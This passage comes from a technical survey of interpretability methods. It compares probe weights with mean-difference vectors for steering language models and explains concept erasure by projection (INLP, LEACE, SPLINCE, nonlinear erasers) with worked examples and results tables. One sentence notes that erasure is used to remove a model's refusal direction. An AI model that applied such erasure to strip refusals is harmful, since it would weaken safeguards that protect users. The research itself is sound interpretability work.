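| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
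| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons between directions trained on factual statements, including comparisons that used two further training sets about the sizes of numbers. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict the difference in effect.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the vector's own probe. This makes the vector equal to the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's direction. A probe at a large angle to the mean difference therefore gets a shorter vector, which may partly explain why it steers less effectively.

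The last two rows of the table also weaken the claim that the mean difference finds *truth*. Those probes were trained on nonfactual texts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They were poor at detecting truth in general, and worse than chance on some datasets, yet their mean difference changed the model's answers substantially. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. An intervention can thus show that a vector affects the answer without showing which of two correlated concepts it represents.

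Adding negations to the training data addresses this second problem. In the statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70B model assigns to the text. In the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Training on both sets keeps the probe from relying on probability instead of truth, whatever the angle between the directions that separate true from false statements in each set. In LLaMA-2-13B, those two directions were opposite in early layers, then roughly orthogonal, and finally aligned in later layers.

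### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker provide a fairer and more detailed comparison. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts: truthfulness, with questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, and sentiment, with Yelp reviews. Instead of comparing only a probe with a mean difference, they tested a family of directions between them,

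w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

A small λ gives a direction that corrects strongly for variation within each class, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as the mean difference itself.

To steer, they added each direction at several strengths and compared the effects at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. They measured disturbance as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. KL divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each model and concept, they set the disturbance level to what the mean difference caused at a fixed, fairly low strength. For truthfulness, the steering effect was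 the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words such as "great" over negative ones such as "terrible".

Probes worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept. They scored a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference and 50% for chance. Steering was strongest when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

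Sadeghi and Becker set a rule for this comparison in advance. For both probing and steering, they took the range of directions within one standard error of the best one. The steering range had to lie further towards the mean difference than the probing range, though the two could overlap. They repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. The rule held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of them the ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no effect on the answers.

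A simple calculation explains much of this. It assumes that the model's behaviour responds only to the part of the added vector that lies along the mean difference. The effect of a direction then depends on its cosine with the mean difference and on how large the added vector can be before side effects reach the limit. Near the best probe, the cosine was only 0.25–0.46, and the added vector could be only 1.3–1.5 times as large as along the mean difference. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91–1.00, but they underestimated several effects, especially in Gemma.

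These cosines also indicate how far real probes tilt from their patterns. In a plane, a cosine of 0.46 or less between a pattern and its filter would require a cosine of about 0.9 or more between the two patterns. In thousands of dimensions, smaller overlaps with many sources of variation can add up to the same tilt. The experiment doesn't show which other concepts change when researchers add the mean difference, because the KL divergence combines every change to the model's predictions into one number.

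### The unstable gain for sentiment

For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference appeared to steer better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, where it had a 27–56% larger effect than the mean difference. But they had estimated the directions from up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". So they ran a second version in which the probe read the same text that they steered. They made a similar change for truthfulness, where the steering prompt had included an extra instruction.

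The table gives effects relative to the mean difference, which has a value of 1. The first number in each cell is from the original texts and the second from the matched ones:

| Concept | Model | Direction at λ = τ | Best direction, chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| | Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
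| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| | Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

With matched texts, the gain for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. With the original texts, the gain appeared at every layer where the mean difference had a positive effect, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one layer. The mismatch between texts is a more likely cause, but the matched version also estimated the directions from much shorter reviews, so the difference in length could explain the change instead.

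The large ratio of 1.87 for Gemma is also weak evidence for the intermediate direction, because the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when Sadeghi and Becker removed the instruction from the prompt. This made the other directions look better by comparison. In all six matched comparisons, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. This ordering is more reliable than any particular best direction.

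Results were weaker for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker estimated its direction from questions the models couldn't answer correctly, and added it to make them say "I don't know" more often. Adding the mean difference raised abstentions by 18–44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, but by only 2–5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer. The best probe produced fewer abstentions than the mean difference in Llama but about as many in Qwen and Gemma. Reusing a probe can therefore work, but researchers have to test it for each concept and model.

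### Probes that steer well

Restricting a probe's weights to directions that affect later layers can improve it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) expresses a small push's effect on a concept's words as a product of three factors. *Capacity* is how much the push changes the model's output. *Responsiveness* is how easily the probability of those words can change in the given context. It is low if the words are very unlikely or almost certain. *Alignment* is the correlation, across words, between the change in the model's score for a word and whether that word is on the concept's list. A negative correlation means the push suppresses the concept.

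Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7–9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23–47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe weights of the same length. This suggests that probes put weight on directions that help with classification but barely affect the output.

For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. They then trained an ordinary linear probe, but projected its weights back into the space spanned by those directions after every training step. They call the result a *causal probe*. Median steering scores, which combine the expression of the concept with the fluency of the text, improved by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

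The improved probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier to calculate. Their main benefit is therefore that a single vector is reasonably good at both probing and steering. The experiment also supports the idea that much of the difference between the two comes from directions that carry information but have little influence on later layers.

The best direction for steering toward a concept varies with context, so even a good fixed direction is a compromise. Shafran and Geva calculated, for each of several contexts, the direction that would most increase the probability of a concept's words. For the same concept, these directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers and more similar in later ones, but their average cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction transferred to another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of that context's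 own best direction. A small cosine between two effective steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that they represent different concepts.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found the same with probes. They studied conflicts between the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and a user's request. For example, the system prompt might require JSON while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts, but linear probes could predict from its activations which it would follow. The best probe was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompts were worded.

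They trained three kinds of probe to predict this one outcome: the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression. The mean difference and the discriminant had an average absolute cosine of 0.022, barely above the 0.016 typical of random directions in this model. The logistic regression weights had average cosines of 0.069 with the mean difference and 0.296 with the discriminant. Each probe separated the outcomes with at least 81% accuracy at its best layer. As in Garg and colleagues' construction, a filter can be almost orthogonal to its pattern and still read it well.

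Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four types of conflict and counted only coherent responses. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of these responses. The Fisher discriminant separated the outcomes best at the layer they steered, but adding it raised the share only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. They also trained a separate logistic regression probe on each type of conflict and averaged the four vectors. Adding this average raised the share to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average gave 39.5%, while the individual probes gave only 11–26%.

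So trained probes can steer well, at least when averaged. Averaging may cancel the parts of each probe that are specific to formatting or tense and leave what the conflicts have in common. But a single probe trained on all four conflicts steered less well than the average, even though the two had high cosine similarity. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute this to the conflicts with the largest differences in activations, which dominated the single probe's weights. They didn't report steering with the mean difference, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage that Sadeghi and Becker found for it. The evidence also comes from only one model, and even the average had almost no effect in two of the eight test conditions.

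### Dual steering

The experiments so far compare candidate vectors by trying them out. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that adding a probe's weights to an activation mixes two different types of object. The weights turn an activation into a score, much as a price per kilogram turns a mass into a cost. Adding the weights to the activation is like adding a price per kilogram to a mass.

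We can add a probe's filter to an activation because both are lists of numbers, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Take the activation h = (1.3, 0.4) and the filter f = (1, −0.75), which give a score of 1. Their sum is (2.3, −0.35). If we double the scale of the first coordinate, the activation becomes (2.6, 0.4), and the filter has to become (0.5, −0.75) to give the same score. Their sum is then (3.1, −0.35), which is (1.55, −0.35) on the old scale, so adding the same probe now gives a different result. The mean difference doesn't have this problem because it is a difference between activations and rescales with them.

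The same distinction matters when researchers move vectors between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models on neutral text. They used the map from the first model to the second to transfer steering vectors. To transfer a probe, they used the reverse map to bring the second model's activations into the first model's space, where the probe's weights could score them. The transferred probes reached 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, although part of that loss may come from imperfect maps.

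*Dual steering* is the method that Park, Nief and colleagues propose to avoid the mismatch. It applies to the final layer, where output vectors score tokens in the same way as probe weights score concepts, so the two are the same type of object. For any activation h, the model's predictions define a *dual coordinate* φ(h), which is the average of all output vectors weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. Dual steering adds the probe weights β there,

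φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ,

and then finds the activation h′ that has this dual coordinate.

The first part of their theorem concerns activations with a given target probe score. If one of them minimises the overall change in predictions, measured by the KL divergence from the original predictions to the new ones, it satisfies the equation for dual steering. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At a minimum among activations with the same score, this gradient must be a multiple of β, since any other component would allow the divergence to be reduced further without changing the score. If we minimise the ordinary distance between activations instead, the same argument leads to adding β directly.

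A small total change could still affect the wrong concepts, so the second part of the theorem needs stronger assumptions. Suppose a model completes "He is my", and we want to change the gender of the next word from mostly male to mostly female:

| Next word | Before | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| father | 45% | 5% |
| mother | 5% | 45% |
| brother | 27% | 3% |
| sister | 3% | 27% |
| friend | 20% | 20% |

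Steering raises the female word's share of each pair's probability from 10% to 90%, but doesn't change either pair's total or the probability of "friend". A distribution is *concept-factorizable* if one number for gender describes the split within every pair. The theorem assumes that the predictions are concept-factorizable, both originally and at every activation with the target score. It also assumes that the probe gives the exact probability of the concept for every possible activation. Under these conditions, the activation that changes the predictions least overall also causes the least change to the "off-target" distribution, which consists of the pairs' totals and the probabilities of the neutral words.

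Orthogonality isn't among these assumptions. Concept-factorizability plays a similar role, but it constrains the model's predictions rather than angles, which makes it closer to functional independence. It is also demanding. A distribution would violate it if the female word had 10% of the probability in the parent pair but 30% in the sibling pair. Park and colleagues say the condition may not always hold in practice. They also call the assumption about the probe "stringent" because training on limited data can't ensure that a probe stays accurate far from those data.

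Finding h′ takes some work, because a large step can lead to a dual coordinate that no activation has. The algorithm therefore moves in small steps. At each one, it solves

(Cov[γ | h] + αI) Δh = εβ

for the change in the activation, Δh. Here γ is an output vector drawn according to the model's current predictions, ε is a small number that sets the size of the step, and α is a small number that keeps the equation solvable. Unlike the causal inner product, which uses one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, dual steering recalculates the matrix from the current predictions at every step.

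Dual steering and the method of Haufe and colleagues both turn probe weights into a direction we can meaningfully add to an activation, but the two directions need not agree. Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance of the activations, which gives the direction in which activations move when the score changes in the data. Dual steering gives the direction that changes the score with the least disturbance to the predictions.

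Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with changes such as verb to third-person verb and English to French. They also steered captions from one object or colour to another in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. Both ordinary and dual steering made the target concept almost certain, but they had different effects on everything else. The researchers measured these effects by the total probability of the concept's pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution and changes in its ranking.

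Dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better. In one Gemma example, the task was to change verbs such as "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. In MetaCLIP-2, when ordinary steering moved the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the best match temporarily became a picture of a cat *and* a dog. With dual steering, the best matches changed from pictures of cats to the corresponding pictures of dogs.

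Ordinary steering did well in some cases, often when the vector was the mean difference between activations. This fits the argument about types, since the mean difference is a vector we can legitimately add to activations. Steering with it kept the total probability of the pairs roughly constant for several concepts and caused little off-target divergence, although the ranking of unrelated outputs could still shift. Dual steering is therefore likely to improve less on mean-difference steering than on adding trained probe weights.

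The tests changed only the vectors that directly determine the model's output probabilities. Adding probe weights at middle layers is also a type mismatch, but there the output vectors no longer provide a simple dual coordinate. Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work.

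## Erasing a concept by projection

Concept erasure changes activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a concept from them. Researchers use it to stop a system from relying on gender or race, to test whether a model depends on a concept, and, in safety work, to remove a model's refusal direction. The simplest version subtracts each activation's component along one direction. If every other concept direction were orthogonal to that direction, the other concepts' contributions would stay the same. In practice, directions overlap and concepts are correlated in the data. A better projection solves the problem of overlap but not the problem of correlation.

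### Iterative nullspace projection

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds an eraser out of linear probes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the probe's weight vector. The results lie in the probe's *null space*, the set of vectors whose inner product with the weights is zero.
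3. Train a new probe on the results and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

In the two-concept example, suppose we want to erase truth (a) and keep formality (b). The best probe is the filter f = (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25, so its unit vector is (0.8, −0.6). The component of h along this vector is 0.8a. Subtracting 0.8a·(0.8, −0.6) from h leaves

(0.36a + 0.6b, 0.48a + 0.8b) = (b + 0.6a)·v.

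The old probe now returns 0 for every statement, but the activations still contain a. They all lie on the line through v, where true statements average 0.6 and false ones −0.6, and a new probe can separate them with about 73% accuracy. The second round removes this line, so every activation becomes zero and b is lost along with a.

INLP fails here because it removes the filter direction, while truth moves activations along the pattern u. If u and v were orthogonal, the filter and pattern would point in the same direction, and one round would remove a and leave b·v intact. With thousands of dimensions, INLP doesn't remove everything so quickly, but it can delete hundreds of directions before the probes fail.

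*Amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a concept. They erased the concept with INLP at one layer, ran the remaining layers and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. A large drop in performance suggests that the model relies on the concept, but only if the erasure removed nothing else that the model needs.

### Which direction has to go

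Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an eraser has to delete. They proved that three statements about a set of activations are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (a family that includes the loss used in logistic regression).
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
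- Every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the concept.

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. If the class averages are all equal, every class therefore gets the same average score. With a convex loss, spread around that average can't lower the expected loss, so the predictor can't do better than giving every example the same score. But if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference improves on the best constant guess.

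Suppose an eraser multiplies each activation h by a matrix P, and let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of h and the concept. After erasure, the covariances are Pc, so the eraser works exactly when Pc = 0. For a yes-or-no concept, c is a multiple of the mean difference, so the direction to delete is the mean difference, not the probe's weights. In the example, c = u.

The condition determines what P deletes but not where the remaining activations end up. An obvious choice is to project orthogonally, by subtracting each activation's component along c. Two earlier methods, *mean projection* and *spectral attribute removal* (SAL), do this and are equivalent for yes-or-no concepts. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", instead chooses the P that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared length of the change. It has three steps:

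1. Whiten the activations by subtracting their mean μ and multiplying by W = Σ_h^(−1/2), where Σ_h is their covariance matrix.
2. Project orthogonally to remove the direction Wc.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by the inverse of W and adding μ back.

For a yes-or-no concept with mean difference Δμ, these steps combine into

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ_h⁻¹ Δμ.

The vector w has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. This makes it an *oblique projection*, which removes a component along one direction but uses a different direction to measure how much to remove. In the two-concept example, w = f, so LEACE subtracts exactly a·u:

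| Method | Subtracted from h | What remains | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 0.8a·(0.8, −0.6) | (b + 0.6a)·v | 0.64 |
| INLP, two rounds | Everything | (0, 0) | 2.00 |
| Orthogonal projection along u | (a + 0.6b)·u | (0, 0.8b) | 1.36 |
| LEACE | a·u | b·v | 1.00 |

One round of INLP makes the smallest edit only because it doesn't fully erase a. Orthogonal projection does erase a, but it also subtracts 0.6b·u, which is part of the formality vector. If a later layer reads truth with f, it gets 0 after LEACE but −0.6b after orthogonal projection, so formal wording counts as evidence that a statement is false.

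### Why the best eraser is oblique

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in the space it projects onto, but projecting onto a different space can erase the concept with a smaller edit. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the concept z, which is also +1 or −1 at random. Only the second coordinate covaries with z. An orthogonal projection sets it to 0, for a mean squared edit of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which carries no information about z. This changes the second coordinate only by z, so the mean squared edit is 1.

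The coordinates that remain after an orthogonal projection are generally correlated with the deleted component, so they can be used to restore part of it without restoring the concept. Whitening removes these correlations. In whitened coordinates, the remaining coordinates can't restore any of the deleted component, so orthogonal projection is the best choice. Undoing the whitening turns this projection into an oblique one in the original coordinates.

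Belrose and colleagues also proved that LEACE makes the smallest edit under every inner product at once, whereas an orthogonal projection depends on the choice of inner product.

However, LEACE doesn't preserve more information than an orthogonal projection along the same direction. Applying LEACE to (0, 0.8b), the result of the orthogonal projection, gives b·v, so we can calculate either result from the other. A linear classifier trained from scratch, without a penalty on large weights, would make the same predictions from both. An oblique projection helps when an existing system takes the erased activations as input without being retrained, as the later layers of a language model often do.

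### Part-of-speech experiments

Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiments on BERT, a language model from 2018. They tried to erase each word's part of speech, using 18 tags such as "noun" and "verb". Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 activation dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

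The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Because INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, the damage it causes is weak evidence about part of speech in particular. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also replaced INLP in amnesic probing, because INLP changes activations in random ways unrelated to the target.

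Since LEACE deletes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fitted each layer's eraser after scrubbing the layers before it, because a change to one layer alters the activations in all the later ones. They then measured how many bits the model needed per byte of text, where fewer is better:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
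|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models depend on something in the part-of-speech directions. But the estimated size of this dependence varies by method. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rises by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL. Belrose and colleagues say that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the causal effect of part of speech. Their version of SAL also lacked the constant term that keeps the average activation unchanged, so the angle of the projection does not explain the whole difference.

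The LEACE figures could also be overestimates. In three of the seven models tested, including Pythia 12B, scrubbing with LEACE made predictions worse than ignoring the context altogether. Part of speech correlates with many other properties of a word, and even the smallest linear edit has to remove whatever covaries with the tags.

Oblique projections can also make activations longer. In the two-concept example, LEACE turns (0, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.8), which is 1.25 times as long. The largest possible factor equals the length of the filter, which is 2.29 for two patterns with a cosine of 0.9. In early scrubbing experiments, activations at some layers grew until the model's output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices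 send c to zero.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether erasing one concept changes others. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to fill in a verb that agrees with "boy". They changed BERT's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to measure completeness and selectivity. *Completeness* is how thoroughly the intervention changed that representation, and *selectivity* is how little it changed the representation of the other noun's number ("keys"). They trained the probes on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that a probe for one wouldn't rely on the other.

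Canby and colleagues found that no method did well on both measures at every layer. Erasing the subject's number was far less reliable than switching it between singular and plural. They tested INLP and one other eraser but not LEACE, so their results don't show whether erasing with an oblique projection would have been as reliable as switching.

### When the concepts are correlated

LEACE works perfectly in the two-concept example because truth and formality are uncorrelated. The 100 French and English texts are the opposite case, because the language and gender directions are orthogonal but the labels have a correlation of 0.6. We can write each text's activation as (x, y), where x is the language coordinate (+1 for French) and y is the gender coordinate (+1 for a man).

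Suppose we want to erase gender. The covariance of the activations with gender is c = (0.6, 1), because French texts are mostly about men. Any linear eraser has to delete this direction, although the model stores gender along (0, 1). LEACE subtracts y·(0.6, 1) and leaves (x − 0.6y, 0):

| Texts | Number | Language coordinate before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, about a man | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
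| French, about a woman | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| English, about a man | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| English, about a woman | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |

The average is now 0 for both men and women, as the theorem requires. But the erasure has made the language coordinate depend on gender, which it didn't before.

The table also shows that linear erasure guarantees little. If we guess "man" whenever the coordinate is positive, we are right in 80 of the 100 texts. The theorem allows this because it concerns convex losses, and the large errors on the other 20 texts offset the benefit of the correct guesses. A nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly because the four kinds of text have four different values.

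An eraser that deletes (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 1) would leave the language coordinate unchanged. We would get this eraser by fitting LEACE to a balanced sample, with 25 texts of each kind. But in the original 100 texts, language alone predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so gender would remain partly predictable. Researchers have to decide whether they want to remove the model's own representation of gender or everything from which a classifier could guess it. When gender and language are correlated, no projection can remove everything that predicts gender without damaging language.

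A similar effect may explain a result from the original LEACE paper. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession, and averaged these gaps over all professions:

| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
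|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap with little loss of accuracy, but refitting the classifier brought most of the bias back. LEACE makes the average activation of all women equal to that of all men, but this guarantee does not extend to women and men within a profession, which is the comparison the gap measures. Similarly, in the table of French and English texts, men and women have the same average overall but different averages within each language.

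### Why probes use the wrong features

Correlation affects INLP through its probes. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can use features of another concept even when it doesn't need them. They assume that the concept to be erased and the model's main task occupy separate coordinates, and that the concept's own coordinates are enough to classify every example correctly. Their probe is a *maximum-margin* classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate.

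A clean probe uses only the concept's coordinates. By the theorem, the trained probe will differ from the clean one if the task coordinates also separate the two classes among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. Tilting the clean probe slightly towards the task coordinates moves those examples further from the boundary. The other examples are far enough away that a slight tilt doesn't make them the nearest, so the margin grows. Because training maximizes the margin, it won't produce the clean probe.

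For instance, suppose that texts state gender more explicitly when it is unexpected. French texts about men are at (1, 1) and English texts about women at (−1, −1), but French texts about women are at (1, −2) and English texts about men at (−1, 2). The clean gender probe (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1) both classify all four correctly. The nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary with the clean probe, while all four are at a distance of 1.34 with the other. Training therefore produces a gender probe that gives language half as much weight as gender. Projecting it out changes the language coordinate from 1 to 0.4 for French texts about men and to 1.6 for French texts about women.

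Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this kind of mixing. Each round also shrinks the activations if its probe has a component that earlier rounds haven't deleted, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activations.

To test this in practice, they first trained main-task classifiers that didn't use the concept at all. They did this by training on examples with only one value of the concept. A good eraser shouldn't affect such a classifier. They then applied INLP and varied how often the concept and task labels agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards:

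| Main task | Concept to erase |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | The author's gender |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | The author's race |
| Does an artificial text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

On the contradiction task, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On the artificial texts, accuracy fell to 50% even without correlation, though more slowly, so repeated deletion is harmful in itself and correlation makes the harm worse.

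Stopping early can also leave a classifier relying on a new feature. With 80% agreement on the artificial texts, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after seven rounds, which is when a user of INLP would normally stop. By then, changing a text's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length.

These results undermine amnesic probing with INLP. The classifiers didn't use the concept, but their accuracy dropped after its removal, and amnesic probing would count that drop as evidence that they did use it. Replacing INLP with LEACE would prevent the damage from deleting hundreds of dimensions, but it would still confuse correlated concepts, because the confusion enters LEACE through the covariance c instead of through a trained probe.

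### Protecting a chosen concept

If researchers know which other concept they need, they can include it in the conditions for the eraser. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLINCE that removes all covariance with the unwanted concept while exactly preserving the activations' covariance with a task label. It is again an oblique projection. If c is the covariance with the unwanted concept and t the covariance with the task label, SPLINCE requires both

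Pc = 0 and Pt = t.

For the 100 texts, with gender as the unwanted concept and language as the task, c = (0.6, 1) and t = (1, 0.6). In two dimensions these conditions determine the eraser completely. It turns (x, y) into

[(x − 0.6y) / 0.64] · (1, 0.6).

LEACE reduces the covariance between the language coordinate and the language label from 1 to 0.64, and SPLINCE restores it to 1. This should help an existing language classifier, whose scores would otherwise shrink. But both methods keep the same quantity, x − 0.6y, so French texts about women still have four times the value of French texts about men. SPLINCE only rescales this quantity, so it separates language from gender no better than LEACE does. It also makes a larger edit, with a mean square of 2.13 compared with 1.36 for LEACE.

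The rescaling grows with the correlation ρ between the labels, because the divisor is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9, SPLINCE multiplies the remaining signal, and any noise in it, by more than 5. If the labels always agree, c and t are the same vector and no matrix can meet both conditions. SPLINCE also protects only the concept researchers name, and *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) points out that the other concepts at risk are usually unknown.

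### Nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure left gender perfectly recoverable in the French and English texts, and a language model's later layers are nonlinear. Nonlinear erasers therefore try to make the whole distribution of activations, not just its average, the same for every value of the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that doing this while preserving everything else is intractable in general without detailed knowledge of how the data are generated. Later methods make additional assumptions about what to preserve.

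Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, return to orthogonal projection. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a subspace in which the projected activations of different classes have nearly indistinguishable distributions. They require the projection to be orthogonal because they want to preserve the distances between activations, which an oblique projection can stretch. LEACE instead aims to move each activation as little as possible on average. LEOPARD has to delete more dimensions than a linear eraser. Its users choose how many, and deleting more strengthens the erasure but also removes more of the other information.

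MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, is designed to keep edited activations similar to those that ordinary text produces. It trains a nonlinear probe and finds, for each activation, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It keeps only the part of this direction along which nearby natural activations vary, moves the activation a small step along it, and repeats. Across 119 test settings with text and images, adding these steps to earlier erasure methods made the concept harder to predict with little harm to the other concepts measured. The restriction probably protects other concepts less when they are strongly correlated with the erased one, since correlated concepts also change together in natural text.

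Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give a nonlinear method with a guarantee. They jointly train an encoder that turns each activation into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept's label. A penalty on any statistical dependence between the code and the concept pushes the encoder to leave the concept out of the code. The encoder can do this without making reconstruction harder because the decoder gets the label separately.

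If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no other code independent of the concept retains more information about the activation. This theorem describes an ideal result, and training may not reach it. It also assumes that everything else in the activation is statistically independent of the concept. This is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated, and it is unrelated to the angle between directions.

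On the biographies, the method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from BERT activations to about 56%, close to the 54% from always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy was still about 74%. With Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method that Simai and colleagues tested, profession accuracy was only 56% at a similar level of erasure, or 61% when Obliviator could use profession labels. They didn't compare their method with MANCE.

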